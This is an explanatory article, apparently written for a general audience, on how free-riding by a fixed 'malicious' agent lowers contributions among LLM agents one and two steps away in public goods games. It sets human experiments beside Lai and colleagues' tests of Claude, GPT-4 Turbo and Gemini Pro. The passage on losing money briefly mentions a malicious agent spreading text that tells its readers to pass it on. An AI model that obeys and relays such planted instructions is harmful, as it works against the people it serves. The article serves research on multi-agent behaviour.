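# How free-riding spreads through networks of LLM agents: effects on direct and second-order neighbours

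## The public goods game, free-riding and neighbours at one and two steps

A public goods game is an economics experiment about paying for something that everyone shares. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among the players, regardless of what each one gave. A player who puts in little or nothing still gets a full share, which economists call free-riding. They have run the game with people for decades. More recently, researchers have run it with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, partly because these models now act in groups on behalf of people and companies.

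Suppose an agent that never gives anything joins a group of these players, who give generously. It plays one game with agent B and takes half of a pot that only B contributed to. B next plays with agent C, which has never met the newcomer, and may contribute less than before. If so, C sees B's low contribution and may contribute less in its own next game with another partner. How far free-riding spreads depends on how much B and C each change their contributions.

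### How a language model plays

In these experiments, an LLM agent is a language model with a short program around it. The program sends the model a text description of the situation (the prompt), extracts the decision from the reply, calculates everyone's earnings and writes the next prompt. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds this way. Each copy got a fixed statement of the rules and payoffs. Every round, it also got a new message with its own past actions and results, whatever it could see of the others' past actions, and a question. It answered with an action and a one-line reason.

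Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, used a simpler prompt for a two-player game. The prompt set out the rules in five numbered steps and asked for a reason, then the word CONTRIBUTE and a dollar amount. Afterwards, a message gave the size of the multiplied pot, the player's half and the player's net gain. The sample message does not state what the partner contributed, so the agent has to infer it from the size of the pot. For example, because the multiplier is 1.3, a player that contributed $100 and learns that the pot came to $130 can tell that its partner contributed nothing.

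A free-rider can influence an agent only if some trace of it gets into that agent's prompt, and experiments differ in how much of the past they show. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put the full history of the game in the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, showed each agent its own last five rounds plus anonymous data on everyone else, and reshuffled the labels every round so that no agent could track a particular free-rider. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which places agents on a social network, the prompt contains only the neighbours' actions and payoffs from the previous round.

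The prompt also lets an agent "learn" from a bad partner without any training. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the game, but the text in the prompt changes, and the model's output depends on that text. Lai and colleagues describe agents as "programming" one another through language in this sense. Ilami and Heydari checked for such influence in their logs. In all six games they ran, the past actions of the peers an agent could see predicted how that agent changed its own action, beyond the general trend of the group.

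"Learn" may still be too strong a word. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the same family, Qwen 2.5, and concluded that they do not revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. Both findings can hold if the models react to the latest figures in the prompt without forming beliefs about the particular players they face. In that case, a bad partner's influence should weaken once the record of that partner drops out of the prompt, though the agent's own lowered contributions may remain there for it to imitate.

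### When free-riding pays

Let each of N players start with an amount e. Player i contributes c<sub>i</sub>, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by m. Player i then ends the round with

payoff<sub>i</sub> = (e − c<sub>i</sub>) + m × (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>N</sub>) / N

The first bracket is what the player kept, and the rest is its share of the pot. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues state the usual condition that m must be larger than 1 but smaller than N. A player who contributes one more dollar gets back m/N dollars. When m is smaller than N, this is less than a dollar, so a player who cares only about its own earnings should contribute nothing, no matter what the others do. The same dollar adds m dollars to what the group receives, so the group gains when m is larger than 1. Seyedin and colleagues used five players and a multiplier of 1.6, which makes m/N equal to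 0.32. Each token contributed costs its owner 0.68 and leaves the group as a whole 0.60 richer.

In Lai and colleagues' game, two players start with $100 each and the multiplier is 1.3. This makes m/N 0.65, so a player who contributes a dollar loses 35 cents and the partner gains 65 cents.

| What the players give | Pot after multiplying | First player ends with | Second player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
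| Both give $100 | $260 | $130 | $130 |
| Neither gives | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| First gives $100, second gives nothing | $130 | $65 | $165 |

If its partner gives everything, an agent earns $165 by free-riding and $130 by giving everything. If the partner gives nothing, the agent earns $100 by free-riding and $65 by giving everything. Free-riding earns $35 more in both cases, but two free-riders each end up with $30 less than two full contributors.

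The formula alone does not predict that free-riding will spread. A player that cares only about its own earnings would give nothing from the start, so a free-rider in the group could not make it give less. Suri and Watts (2011) make a related point about human players in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. In a coordination game, players earn by matching each other, so a neighbour's switch gives a player a reason to switch too, and the change can spread along a chain. The incentive to follow a neighbour is weaker in a public goods game. Free-riding therefore spreads only if players respond to one another's giving for some other reason, usually conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more and less when they give less.

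Researchers have not agreed on how low a contribution must be to count as free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a free-rider when it contributes a quarter of its money or less, while Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperative. An agent that gives one token out of 20 is therefore a free-rider under the first definition but a cooperator under the second. Even when the cooperation rate is near 100%, contributions may be quite small, so the average contribution is a safer measure of how free-riding spreads.

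A malicious agent is a free-rider whose behaviour the experimenter has fixed in advance. It contributes nothing (or, in games about harvesting a shared stock, takes too much) whatever the others do, so it influences the other players without being influenced by them. Despite the name, it may be a single line of code. By contrast, a model that free-rides without being instructed to may contribute more in response to the group. In the experiments of Seyedin and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen Plus gave nothing in groups made up of its own copies, but almost 19 tokens out of 20 when it was grouped with four more cooperative models under an elected manager with the power to punish.

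### One step away and two steps away

In a simple example, four agents, A, B, C and D, are in a line, and A is malicious. A plays one game with B, then B plays with C, then C plays with D. The direct, or first-order, effect is the change A causes in B's contribution to the game with C. The second-order effect is the change A causes in C's contribution to the game with D. C has never played with A and has only seen what B did.

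D is included because both players in a game choose before seeing each other's choice. C's contribution against B cannot yet reflect what B gave, so B's behaviour can affect C's contribution only in C's next game.

Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, built this line with human players. The computer played the first position and gave either 9 of its 10 tokens or 1. Players one step away then gave about 1.9 tokens more when the computer had given 9 than when it had given 1. Two steps away, the difference was 0.29 tokens, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Each extra token from the computer therefore corresponded to 0.24 more tokens from the next player and 0.04 more from the one after.

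An earlier paper, *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010), had found an effect at two steps. It reanalysed games in which people changed groups every round and never met the same person twice. Each extra unit that someone gave was associated with 0.19 more units from that person's partners in the next round, and 0.07 more from the partners' later partners. Human studies therefore conflict on whether a second-order effect exists, but any such effect is small compared with the direct one. LLM agents may not behave the same way, but the human figures are a useful comparison.

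Direct and second-order neighbours are easy to tell apart when agents are arranged in a line, but many LLM experiments don't use that arrangement. When all players share a single pot, every other player is a direct partner of the malicious agent, and nobody is two steps away. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), for instance, puts one agent of a different type among three that are alike, in a four-player game. In a design like that, the three similar agents react over successive rounds both to the different agent and to each other's reactions, and the total change mixes the two. The design can show whether the group keeps cooperating, but it can't isolate a second-order effect.

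"Neighbour" also has two meanings. An agent may share a pot with another agent or observe what it did, and either can happen without the other. Ilami and Heydari place all ten agents in the same game, but by default each agent sees only an anonymous summary of the group's result. They then add links that let one agent see another's past actions.

### Losing money is not the same as changing behaviour

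B loses money to A even if B's behaviour never changes. In the two-player game, a B that always gives $100 ends with $130 when paired with a full contributor and $65 when paired with a malicious agent. Suri and Watts gave their players a similar example, in which five players have 10 points each. Someone who gives all 10 earns 20 points when the four neighbours do the same, and 7.2 when each of them gives only 2. Evidence that free-riding has spread therefore has to come from what the other agents contribute, not from a fall in the group's earnings after a free-rider arrives.

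The loss itself also stops at B, and can affect C only if B changes its behaviour. If B keeps giving $100 to the next game, C earns just as much as before and has nothing to react to.

A malicious agent can also spread text with an instruction to pass it on. This text spreads when recipients follow the instruction, so it requires neither a game nor another agent's bad behaviour to imitate.

### The need for a matched control

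Comparing what B gave before and after meeting A does not isolate A's effect, because contributions drift anyway. In the all-human games of Suri and Watts, average giving fell over the ten rounds with no planted free-rider. LLM agents' contributions may drift upwards instead. In Teo's ten-round, four-player game, the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at every model size.

Suppose B gives $70 before meeting A and $50 after. If agents like B would have increased their giving to $80 over the same games without A, then A lowered B's giving by $30, not by the observed $20. If they would have reduced it to $55, A lowered B's giving by only $5.

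Isolating a malicious agent's effect requires a control group that has the same model, prompt and sequence of games but no malicious agent, and is measured over the same rounds. The effect is the difference between the two groups. The models must match because their baseline contributions vary widely. Seyedin and colleagues found that, with no manager and no communication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 10 tokens out of 20 on average and xAI's Grok 3 gave about 1.5. A model that already gives almost nothing can't give much less, so it could be mistaken for one that resists bad influence.

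The control group should also have an ordinary agent in place of the malicious one, instead of one fewer player, because the return on a contributed token depends on the number of players. With a multiplier of 1.6, going from five players to four raises that return from 0.32 to 0.40.

In one set of games, Suri and Watts planted computer players who always gave the maximum. They compared people two steps away from these players with people in the same network positions in games without planted players. Those two steps away gave slightly less, so the generosity had not spread to them. The experiment had no planted free-riders, so it did not test whether selfishness would spread further.

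Liu and colleagues compared chains that began with a selfish player to chains that began with a generous one. This shows that the first player affected giving, but not whether the selfish player lowered it or the generous player raised it. To distinguish these effects, they had to compare players' giving before and after they met the selfish or generous partner. Players who met the selfish partner cut their giving from about 4.5 tokens to 2.8, while those who met the generous one hardly changed theirs. A third set of chains with an ordinary first player would have distinguished the effects more directly.

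Among the LLM studies, *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has the right kind of baseline. Its groups of ten agents contain zero, one or two players with fixed behaviour, and all play ten rounds, but each condition has only three runs. Lai and colleagues did measure LLM agents at both one and two steps from a malicious player, but they compared each agent only with its own earlier giving. They report no results for a chain without the malicious player, so their figures include any change in giving that would have happened anyway.

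## Conditional cooperation: how free-riding passes from player to player

Conditional cooperation can spread free-riding to players who never met the free-rider. In a simple model, how far it spreads depends on how strongly each player reacts.

### A model with one number

Suppose each agent has a usual amount, u, which it gives as long as its neighbours give u too. When they give something else, it moves part of the way towards their average:

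next contribution = (1 − b) × u + b × (average of what its neighbours gave)

The response slope b is the number of dollars an agent cuts from its contribution for each dollar its neighbours fall short on average. An agent's shortfall is therefore b times the average shortfall of its neighbours. An agent with b = 0 ignores its neighbours, and an agent with b = 1 copies their average contribution.

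In the earlier line of agents A, B, C and D, each agent reacts only to its previous partner. If the usual amount is $80 and b is 0.5, a malicious A that gives nothing falls $80 short. B then falls $40 short in its game with C, C falls $20 short in its game with D, and D falls $10 short in its next game. The shortfall k steps after A is b<sup>k</sup> times A's shortfall.

Although the amount shrinks at each step, B, C, D and all later agents on a long chain together withhold 40 + 20 + 10 + … = $80, as much as the malicious agent withheld. With b = 0.8, they withhold $320.

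In many groups influence runs both ways. Picture a long line in which every agent watches the neighbour on each side and the rounds repeat until contributions settle. Let r be the factor by which the shortfall shrinks per step. An agent with shortfall s then has one neighbour with shortfall s/r, on the side of the malicious agent, and one with shortfall rs, on the far side. The rule requires

s = b × (s/r + rs) / 2

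Cancelling s and rearranging gives br² − 2r + b = 0, which has two solutions. One is larger than 1 whenever b is below 1, and would mean that the effect grew with distance. The other is

r = (1 − √(1 − b²)) / b

With b = 0.8, the square root is 0.6 and r is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| Steps from the malicious agent | One-way chain, b = 0.5 | One-way chain, b = 0.8 | Two-way line, b = 0.5 | Two-way line, b = 0.8 |
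|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 1 | $40 | $64 | $21.40 | $40 |
| 2 | $20 | $51.20 | $5.70 | $20 |
| 3 | $10 | $41 | $1.50 | $10 |

For the same slope, the shortfall fades faster on the two-way line, because half of each agent's average comes from the neighbour farther from the malicious agent, whose contribution is closer to normal. This difference disappears as b approaches 1. At b = 0.9, r is 0.63, and at b = 0.99 it is 0.87. At b = 1, the square root is zero, so r is 1 and the shortfall doesn't fade at all. One malicious agent then eventually reduces every agent's contribution to zero, although the effect takes about four times as many rounds to spread twice as far.

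When everyone shares a single pot, the same rule lowers each of the other agents' contributions by the same amount. In a group of five with b = 0.5 and one malicious agent, the other four each settle at $16 below their usual $80. Each of them sees shortfalls of $80, $16, $16 and $16 from the rest of the group, which average $32, and half of that is $16. With b = 0.8 they settle at $40 below, and with b = 1 they give nothing.

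### What would break the model

The rule assumes that agents react to every shortfall, in proportion to its size and always in the same direction, but they may do none of these things.

Some agents may react only when the shortfall passes a threshold. If agents with b = 0.5 ignore any shortfall under $30, B and C still cut their giving by $40 and $20, but D sees only C's $20 cut and gives its usual amount. An all-or-nothing threshold can have the opposite effect. If every agent gives $80 when its last partner gave at least $50, and otherwise gives nothing, then B gives nothing, so C gives nothing, and so does every later agent in the chain.

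Forgiveness makes the reaction weaker or shorter. An agent that randomly overlooks half of its bad games has an average slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the average shortfall shrinks from $80 to $20 to $5 from one player to the next. The basic rule is already fairly forgiving, since an agent goes back to giving $80 as soon as its latest partner gives $80. An agent that never went back would give $40 to every later partner and start a new chain with each.

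Punishment gives players a separate reason to keep contributing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that people pay to punish free-riders even when they gain nothing by it, and punish more heavily the further someone falls below the group's standard. A player who expects a fine may keep giving after meeting a free-rider, which lowers b. Fines would not affect a malicious agent whose behaviour is fixed.

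Some agents may compensate by giving more to make up for what a free-rider withholds, so their slope is negative. With b = −0.25, B responds to A's $80 shortfall by giving $100, which is $20 more than usual. C responds to the extra $20 by cutting its own contribution to $75. The effect changes sign and shrinks at every step.

Players might also copy whoever earns the most, regardless of the average contribution. Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues (2014) modelled this in *A cooperate-defect model for the spread of deviant behavior in social networks*, where players drift towards the behaviour of higher-earning neighbours. The less cooperative player in a pair always earns more, so the more cooperative one does the copying. They proved that if every player is linked to every other, all of them end up at the starting level of the least cooperative one. By contrast, with averaging and b = 0.5,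 four players facing one free-rider reduce their usual giving by only a fifth. The effect of a free-rider therefore depends heavily on whether players respond to contributions or to earnings, and a prompt that lists the neighbours' payoffs lets an LLM agent copy the highest earner.

### How strongly people respond

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured conditional cooperation directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* by having 44 students in Zurich fill in a table. The students were in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens. They wrote down how many they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. The experimenters picked one person per group at random and applied that person's table to what the others had actually given, so careless answers could cost them money. The students played the game only once, so they had no reason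 to build a reputation.

Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zero in every row. Six had "hump-shaped" tables, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then giving less and less as the others gave more. Even the conditional cooperators tended to favour themselves. Only four matched the others exactly, and only about 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave. The general pattern has held up well in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 of them, with more than 7,000 observations, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent and unconditional generosity was very rare.

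Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and fitted a line to the average table:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average of the others)

This has the same form as the response-slope model, with b = 0.425. The usual amount is the level at which a person would give exactly what the others give, which is 0.956/0.575, or about 1.7 tokens out of 20. A group of average people that starts above this level will therefore fall towards it even without a planted free-rider. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. They gave about 8 tokens on average at the start and roughly 0.64 tokens less each round. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded from simulations that giving would decline even if nobody were a pure free-rider, because people match others only partly.

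But a single slope can't describe how players respond to both a brief and a permanent free-rider. Before each round the students also guessed what the others would give, and they adjusted these guesses gradually. Each new guess was about 0.57 times the old guess plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. The students' contributions followed these guesses more closely than their tables implied. Multiplied together, the estimates give a drop of about 0.3 tokens in a student's contribution for each token by which the others' giving falls for one round, but more than 0.7 if it stays low indefinitely. An experiment that exposes players to a free-rider for one game may therefore find a much smaller b than one that leaves the free-rider in place.

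These slopes measure how a player responds to its partners' average contribution. One free-rider among three partners lowers that average by only a third of what it withholds, so with a slope of 0.425, the player contributes about 0.14 fewer tokens for each token the free-rider withholds.

### Do contributions spread past the first step?

The idea that giving spreads to strangers comes largely from Fowler and Christakis. They reanalysed games in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four, with 20 units each. In one version, players could pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions. No two players met more than once, so nobody could take revenge or build a reputation. If F played with E, and E later played with A, any influence of F on A had to pass through E.

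The estimates below show how many more units a person gave for each extra unit given by someone at each distance. The last column shows what the response-slope model would predict if each step multiplied the effect by 0.19.

| Steps away | Ordinary game | Game with punishment | 0.19 multiplied at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03, not distinguishable from zero | 0.06 | 0.007 |
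| 4 | 0.00, not distinguishable from zero | −0.02, not distinguishable from zero | 0.001 |

The second step fits the model fairly well. The 95% interval for the 0.07 runs from 0.03 to 0.10, which just includes the model's 0.04. Fowler and Christakis also tested whether F influenced A through E. Each extra unit from F went with 0.28 more from E, and each extra unit from E went with 0.24 more from A. The product is about 0.07, which matches the whole two-step effect. Once they accounted for E's contribution, the remaining link between F and A was indistinguishable from zero.

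The third step is harder to believe. Fowler and Christakis are best known for the claim that cooperation spreads "up to three degrees of separation", but the effect at the third step is significant only in the game with punishment. There it is about as large as at the second step, and roughly ten times what the model predicts. An influence that passes from person to person should fade with each step, so something else may have contributed to this estimate. For example, if people in one session happened to give more overall, strangers' contributions would look linked. When Fowler and Christakis added a separate baseline for each participant, which removes such differences between sessions, the direct effect remained large, but this doesn't settle whether those differences contributed to the estimate for the third step.

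Small effects on each person can add up across a group. Each player has three partners in a round, and those partners have nine new partners between them in the next. Fowler and Christakis calculate that one extra unit given in the first round of the ordinary game led direct partners to give 1.8 more units in total over the later rounds, and partners' partners to give 1.2 more. They expect a cut in giving to spread in the same way. These totals are probably too high, because their method estimates what people would have given without the game's limits of 0 and 20 units.

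Fowler and Christakis found no evidence that punishing itself spreads, but its effect on giving reached people two steps away. If F spent one unit punishing E, A gave 0.13 units more two rounds later, presumably because E had started giving more. Punishment raised how much people gave, but their response to a partner's contribution was almost the same with and without it.

### Why a fixed network gave a different answer

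Suri and Watts placed 24 people at a time in networks where each person had the same five neighbours for all ten rounds. In one set of 30 games, the computer played four of the positions and gave either all 10 points or nothing in every round. Nearly every human player was next to exactly one computer player. Generous computer players raised the giving of the people around them and free-riding ones lowered it, which is good evidence that both generosity and free-riding affect direct neighbours. The games provide little evidence on how the effect changes with distance, because each person was also two steps from the other computer players.

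To test the effect of distance, Suri and Watts ran another 20 games with the four plants placed in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had no plant as a neighbour. In these games, people two steps from the generous plants gave slightly less than usual. Suri and Watts checked whether their pool of players had simply become less generous over the months, and found that it had not.

They attributed the conflict with Fowler and Christakis to the reshuffled groups. The same person plays each round with different partners, so "distance" partly measures how long a person's own habits last instead of how far influence travels between people. This is a fair objection to some of the results, such as the finding that a generous partner still affected a person's giving several rounds later. It is less convincing for the two-step estimate, because F, E and A are three different people and A never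 met F, as a second-order effect requires.

The differences in design probably matter more. When a player has five neighbours, each one accounts for only a fifth of the average the player responds to. Suppose ordinary players give 5 points, a planted player gives 10 and b is 0.5. A player with one planted neighbour sees an average that is 1 point higher and gives 0.5 points more. Someone two steps from the planted player, with two such neighbours out of five, sees an average that is 0.2 points higher and gives 0.1 points more. Twenty games with human players could easily be too few to detect a difference that small. Finding no effect at the second step is therefore weak evidence against the model, though it does rule out a large effect.

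The behaviour of people next to two generous plants was a stronger challenge to the model, which predicts that they give the most. They gave more than people with no plant nearby but less than people next to only one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity encourages free-riding, a pattern similar to the hump-shaped tables of the Zurich students. Free-riding is easier in a fixed network than in groups that change every round, because a player soon learns that a certain neighbour will give 10 points whatever happens.

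None of the games with paired plants included planted free-riders, whose influence might have spread further than that of generous plants. Players are tempted to exploit a neighbour who gives everything, and this weakened the spread of generosity. A neighbour who gives nothing can't be exploited, so the same reaction may not weaken the spread of selfishness.

### Selfishness may spread more easily than generosity

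*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, including Fowler and Christakis, 2013) compared how cooperation and defection spread. Groups of about 20 people played on a network. In each round, a player either cooperated, giving up 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour got 100, or defected and gave up nothing. Some networks stayed fixed. In others, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after every round and let one member of each chosen pair make or break the link.

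Defection spread in every kind of network. Across all of them, moving from no cooperating neighbours to only cooperating neighbours multiplied a defector's odds of switching to cooperation by about 3.5, but divided a cooperator's odds of switching to defection by about 15. In the fastest-changing networks, cooperation didn't spread until about the fifth round, when people had mostly stopped forming new links. Jordan and colleagues think that early on, defectors switched to cooperation to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours did. Cooperators had the same reason to keep cooperating, yet many defected when their neighbours did, perhaps because people will pay to retaliate against unfair treatment.

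The results differ from those of Fowler and Christakis, who found that people reacted about equally to high and low contributions. The games gave players different reasons to react. When groups change every round, players can't retaliate against a defector or win over a partner. In a network with lasting ties, a player who defects after being cheated can hurt the person who cheated them. Players in Jordan and colleagues' experiment also had to treat all their neighbours alike, so anyone who retaliated against one defector withdrew help from cooperative neighbours too. Retaliation could therefore spread selfishness to people who had never met the original defector. Jordan and colleagues measured only the response to direct neighbours, so they can't confirm that it spread that far.

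The other human experiments don't agree on the asymmetry either. Suri and Watts found that people adjusted downwards about as readily as upwards, while Liu and colleagues found a clear response only to the selfish partner. If the downward response is stronger, a slope measured with generous players would underestimate how far free-riding spreads.

### Watching a cheat and losing to one

Someone who shares a pot with a free-rider both sees the free-riding and loses money to it, and these could have separate effects. Seeing it may lead them to conclude that selfish behaviour is normal or goes unpunished, while losing money may make them angry and lead them to take it out on the next person.

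In *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, Kim and Tsvetkova (2020) tried to separate the two outside the laboratory. They studied PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a shooting game in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team remains. Some players cheat with software that, for example, aims for them. The data covered 1,146,941 matches played on one South Korean server in March 2019 by almost two million players, 6,161 of whom the company banned for cheating. The game draws opponents at random from a very large pool, so victims are unlikely to meet a cheater again and take revenge.

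Kim and Tsvetkova classed a player as an observer if a cheater killed at least two others while that player was still in the match, and as a victim if a cheater killed that player. They counted how often observers and victims began cheating within seven days. Some of this would happen by chance, so they compared the real count with counts from shuffled data. They shuffled the players' positions within each match 1,000 times, keeping teams together and cheaters separate from honest players.

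Players who had only watched cheaters or only been their victims didn't take up cheating more often than expected from the shuffled matches. Only players who had both watched cheaters and been their victims took up cheating unusually often, and the evidence was strongest for those who had watched cheaters at least twice and been killed by them at least twice. A stricter definition of watching and being a victim gave similar results.

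The evidence has large gaps. Kim and Tsvetkova's method can detect an effect but not measure its size, and they judge the spread of cheating in this game to be weak. They also estimated when each player began to cheat, and for about 70% of the cheaters they put the start at two days before the ban. An earlier laboratory experiment by Tsvetkova and Macy found that being a victim of theft was enough to make people steal from others, while knowing about thefts was not. Both studies suggest that watching alone has little effect, but their results differ on whether being a victim is enough on its own. The distinction between watching and being a victim matters for LLM agents whenever a network link lets one agent see another's behaviour without sharing a pot with it.

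The importance of repeated exposure raises another problem for the response-slope model. Sociologists use the term "complex contagion" for behaviour that people adopt only after several others have done so, often because going first is costly or risky. Meeting one adopter several times can also make adoption more likely, but that is repeated simple contagion, just as living with a sick person makes infection more likely than passing one in the street. Kim and Tsvetkova couldn't distinguish the two because they treated several encounters with one cheater the same as encounters with several cheaters.

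If free-riding can spread through repeated contact with a single free-rider, a malicious agent that stays in the group will eventually affect its neighbours, and they may affect theirs. If an agent changes only when two different neighbours free-ride, one malicious agent on a line can't spread its behaviour at all, because each agent next to it has no second free-riding neighbour. Under the same rule, two malicious agents in a fully connected group of five would turn the other three at once.

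## What one malicious agent did to players one and two steps away

Lai and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have measured LLM agents' behaviour at both one and two steps from a free-rider. In their experiment, agents with no shared past cut their contributions by about half after meeting the free-rider, and the agents they played next cut theirs by even more. People in similar experiments barely reacted at the second step. But Lai and colleagues' experiment has no proper control group, so part of the drop may have other causes.

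These agents were only a comparison group. Lai and colleagues mainly wanted to show that agents that had chatted with one another beforehand would resist a bad influence, and those agents did resist it better. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2024 as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view or a research agenda. Lai and colleagues call their experiments exploratory.

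### Three games in a row

Each replay consists of three of the two-player, $100 games described earlier, and the players correspond to agents A, B, C and D in the line.

| Game | Players | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B's usual contribution |
| 2 | B and C | B's contribution after meeting A, and C's usual contribution |
| 3 | C and D | C's contribution after meeting B |

Agent A is malicious. Agents B, C and D are copies of the same model, and each is new to the game when it first plays. Lai and colleagues call B "first-order infected" once it has played A, and C "second-order infected" once it has played B. They report nothing about D.

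Lai and colleagues treat the drop from a player's first contribution to its second as the effect of its bad partner. They ran the sequence 20 times with the same instructions, so the results varied only because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The 20 runs are repeated samples of one model's behaviour, whereas 20 human participants would also differ in how trusting or selfish they are. A statistically significant result therefore applies to that model under that prompt, and might not hold if the prompt were reworded.

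### The second drop was at least as large as the first

As player B, Claude 2.1, Anthropic's leading model when the study began, gave an average of $72.50 at first and $34 after meeting A. As player C, it gave $80 at first and $27 after meeting B. Both drops were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Lai and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude 3 Opus. Contributions again fell at both steps, but the researchers give no significance tests for those drops.

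The first four columns of figures below come from the paper or were found by subtracting its figures. The last two were calculated from the averages it reports.

| Player | Partner gave | Gave at first | Gave next | Drop | Lost in its first game | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, one step away (B) | $0 | $72.50 | $34.00 | $38.50 | $25.38 | 0.53 |
| Claude 2.1, two steps away (C) | $34.00 | $80.00 | $27.00 | $53.00 | $5.90 | 1.15 |
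| Claude 3 Opus, one step away (B) | $0 | $65.75 | $39.75 | $26.00 | $23.01 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus, two steps away (C) | $39.75 | $82.85 | $55.50 | $27.35 | $3.16 | 0.63 |

The paper charts the drops for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro but gives only the p-values in the text. Contributions fell significantly at the first and second steps for both GPT-4 Turbo (p < 0.001 and p = 0.022) and Gemini Pro (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001). Four models from three companies gave less at both steps, so the result is unlikely to be specific to Claude 2.1.

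Claude 2.1's second drop was larger than its first, both in dollars and as a share of the starting contribution (66% against 53%). Claude 3 Opus's two drops were about the same in dollars, but the second was somewhat smaller as a share of the starting contribution (33% against 40%).

The Claude 3 Opus comparison is also shaky because B and C had different starting averages. These should have been about equal, since both players were in the same position in their first games, with the same instructions and no history. They differed by $7.50 for Claude 2.1 and by $17.10 for Claude 3 Opus, presumably by chance. Pooling each model's two starting averages gives Claude 2.1 a start of $76.25 and drops of $42.25 and $49.25. Claude 3 Opus then starts at $74.30, with drops of $34.55 and $18.80. Claude 2.1's second drop is still larger than its first, but Claude 3 Opus's second drop is now smaller.

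Pooling is not clearly better than comparing each player with itself, because a player's first contribution stays in its prompt and may influence the next one. A copy that happened to start high might therefore have stayed high. But a claim that free-riding gets stronger with distance would have to rely on the results from Claude 2.1 alone.

### A small loss and a large cut

C's reaction is surprising because C had lost little. A player that gives g dollars to a partner who gives p gets back 0.65 × (g + p), for a net gain of 0.65p − 0.35g. B gave $72.50 to a partner who gave nothing, and lost about $25. C gave $80 to a partner who gave $34, and lost about $6. Yet C then cut its contribution by $53, more than B's cut of $38.50. Average losses can be calculated from these average contributions because the formula is linear.

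The response slopes in the table show the same thing. Each slope is a player's drop in contribution divided by its partner's shortfall, assuming that players expect their partners to give as much as they do. A gave $72.50 less than B, and B cut its contribution by $38.50, or 53 cents per dollar of shortfall. B gave $46 less than C, and C cut its contribution by $53, or $1.15 per dollar. Lai and colleagues didn't estimate these slopes, which are rough and would change with a different assumption about what players expect.

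A slope above 1 would mean free-riding grows as it spreads. If every later Claude 2.1 player reacted as C did, D would give $61 less than usual in its next game, the player after that would give $70 less, and the one after that would give nothing. With Claude 3 Opus's second slope of 0.63, the drop would shrink from $27 to $17 to $11. Nobody has measured a third step, so neither forecast has direct support.

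The human figures are much lower. In the line of human players that Liu and colleagues studied, each token the first player withheld reduced contributions by 0.24 tokens one step away and 0.04 two steps away. The two-step figures are about 0.66 for Claude 2.1 and 0.33 for Claude 3 Opus, if A's shortfall is measured against what C usually gave. That gap is very large, although the comparison isn't quite fair because only the LLM figures include any general drift in contributions.

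One possible explanation is that Claude 2.1 reacted more to whether it lost money than to how much it lost. A player loses money whenever its partner gives less than about 54% of what the player gave, so a player that gives $80 loses money if its partner gives less than $43. B gave only $34 on average, so a typical C would have learned that it had lost a little money. If any loss makes a player cut its giving sharply, each player can pass on nearly the whole effect to the next, as in the earlier all-or-nothing example.

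One player's stated reason fits this explanation. It wrote that "contributing a smaller amount is prudent given the risk of unequal contributions", which expresses caution about being exploited and no wish to punish anyone. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, and Lai and colleagues selected this one remark from many.

The averages also don't show how individual players behaved. An average of $34 could mean that nearly every B gave about $34, or that a third of them gave $100 and the rest gave nothing. In the second case, most Cs would have met a B who gave nothing, and their large average cut would be less puzzling. The contributions from each replay would show which happened, but the paper reports only averages with error bars.

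Claude 2.1 may also give less in its second game whatever its partner did. B gave $34 after its partner gave nothing, while C gave $27 after its partner gave $34. If players responded in proportion to what their partners gave, C should have given more than B. The $7 difference is small enough to be chance, but the figures show no sign that a less selfish partner led to a smaller cut.

Claude 3 Opus looks more like a conditional cooperator. It gave $39.75 after playing with a partner who gave nothing and $55.50 after one who gave $39.75, an increase of about 40 cents for each extra dollar the partner gave. If that trend continued in a straight line, a player whose partner gave a normal $74 would give about $69 in its second game, not far below where it started. Most of the drop would then be due to the bad partner. This is only weak evidence, because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

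### How a review changed the result

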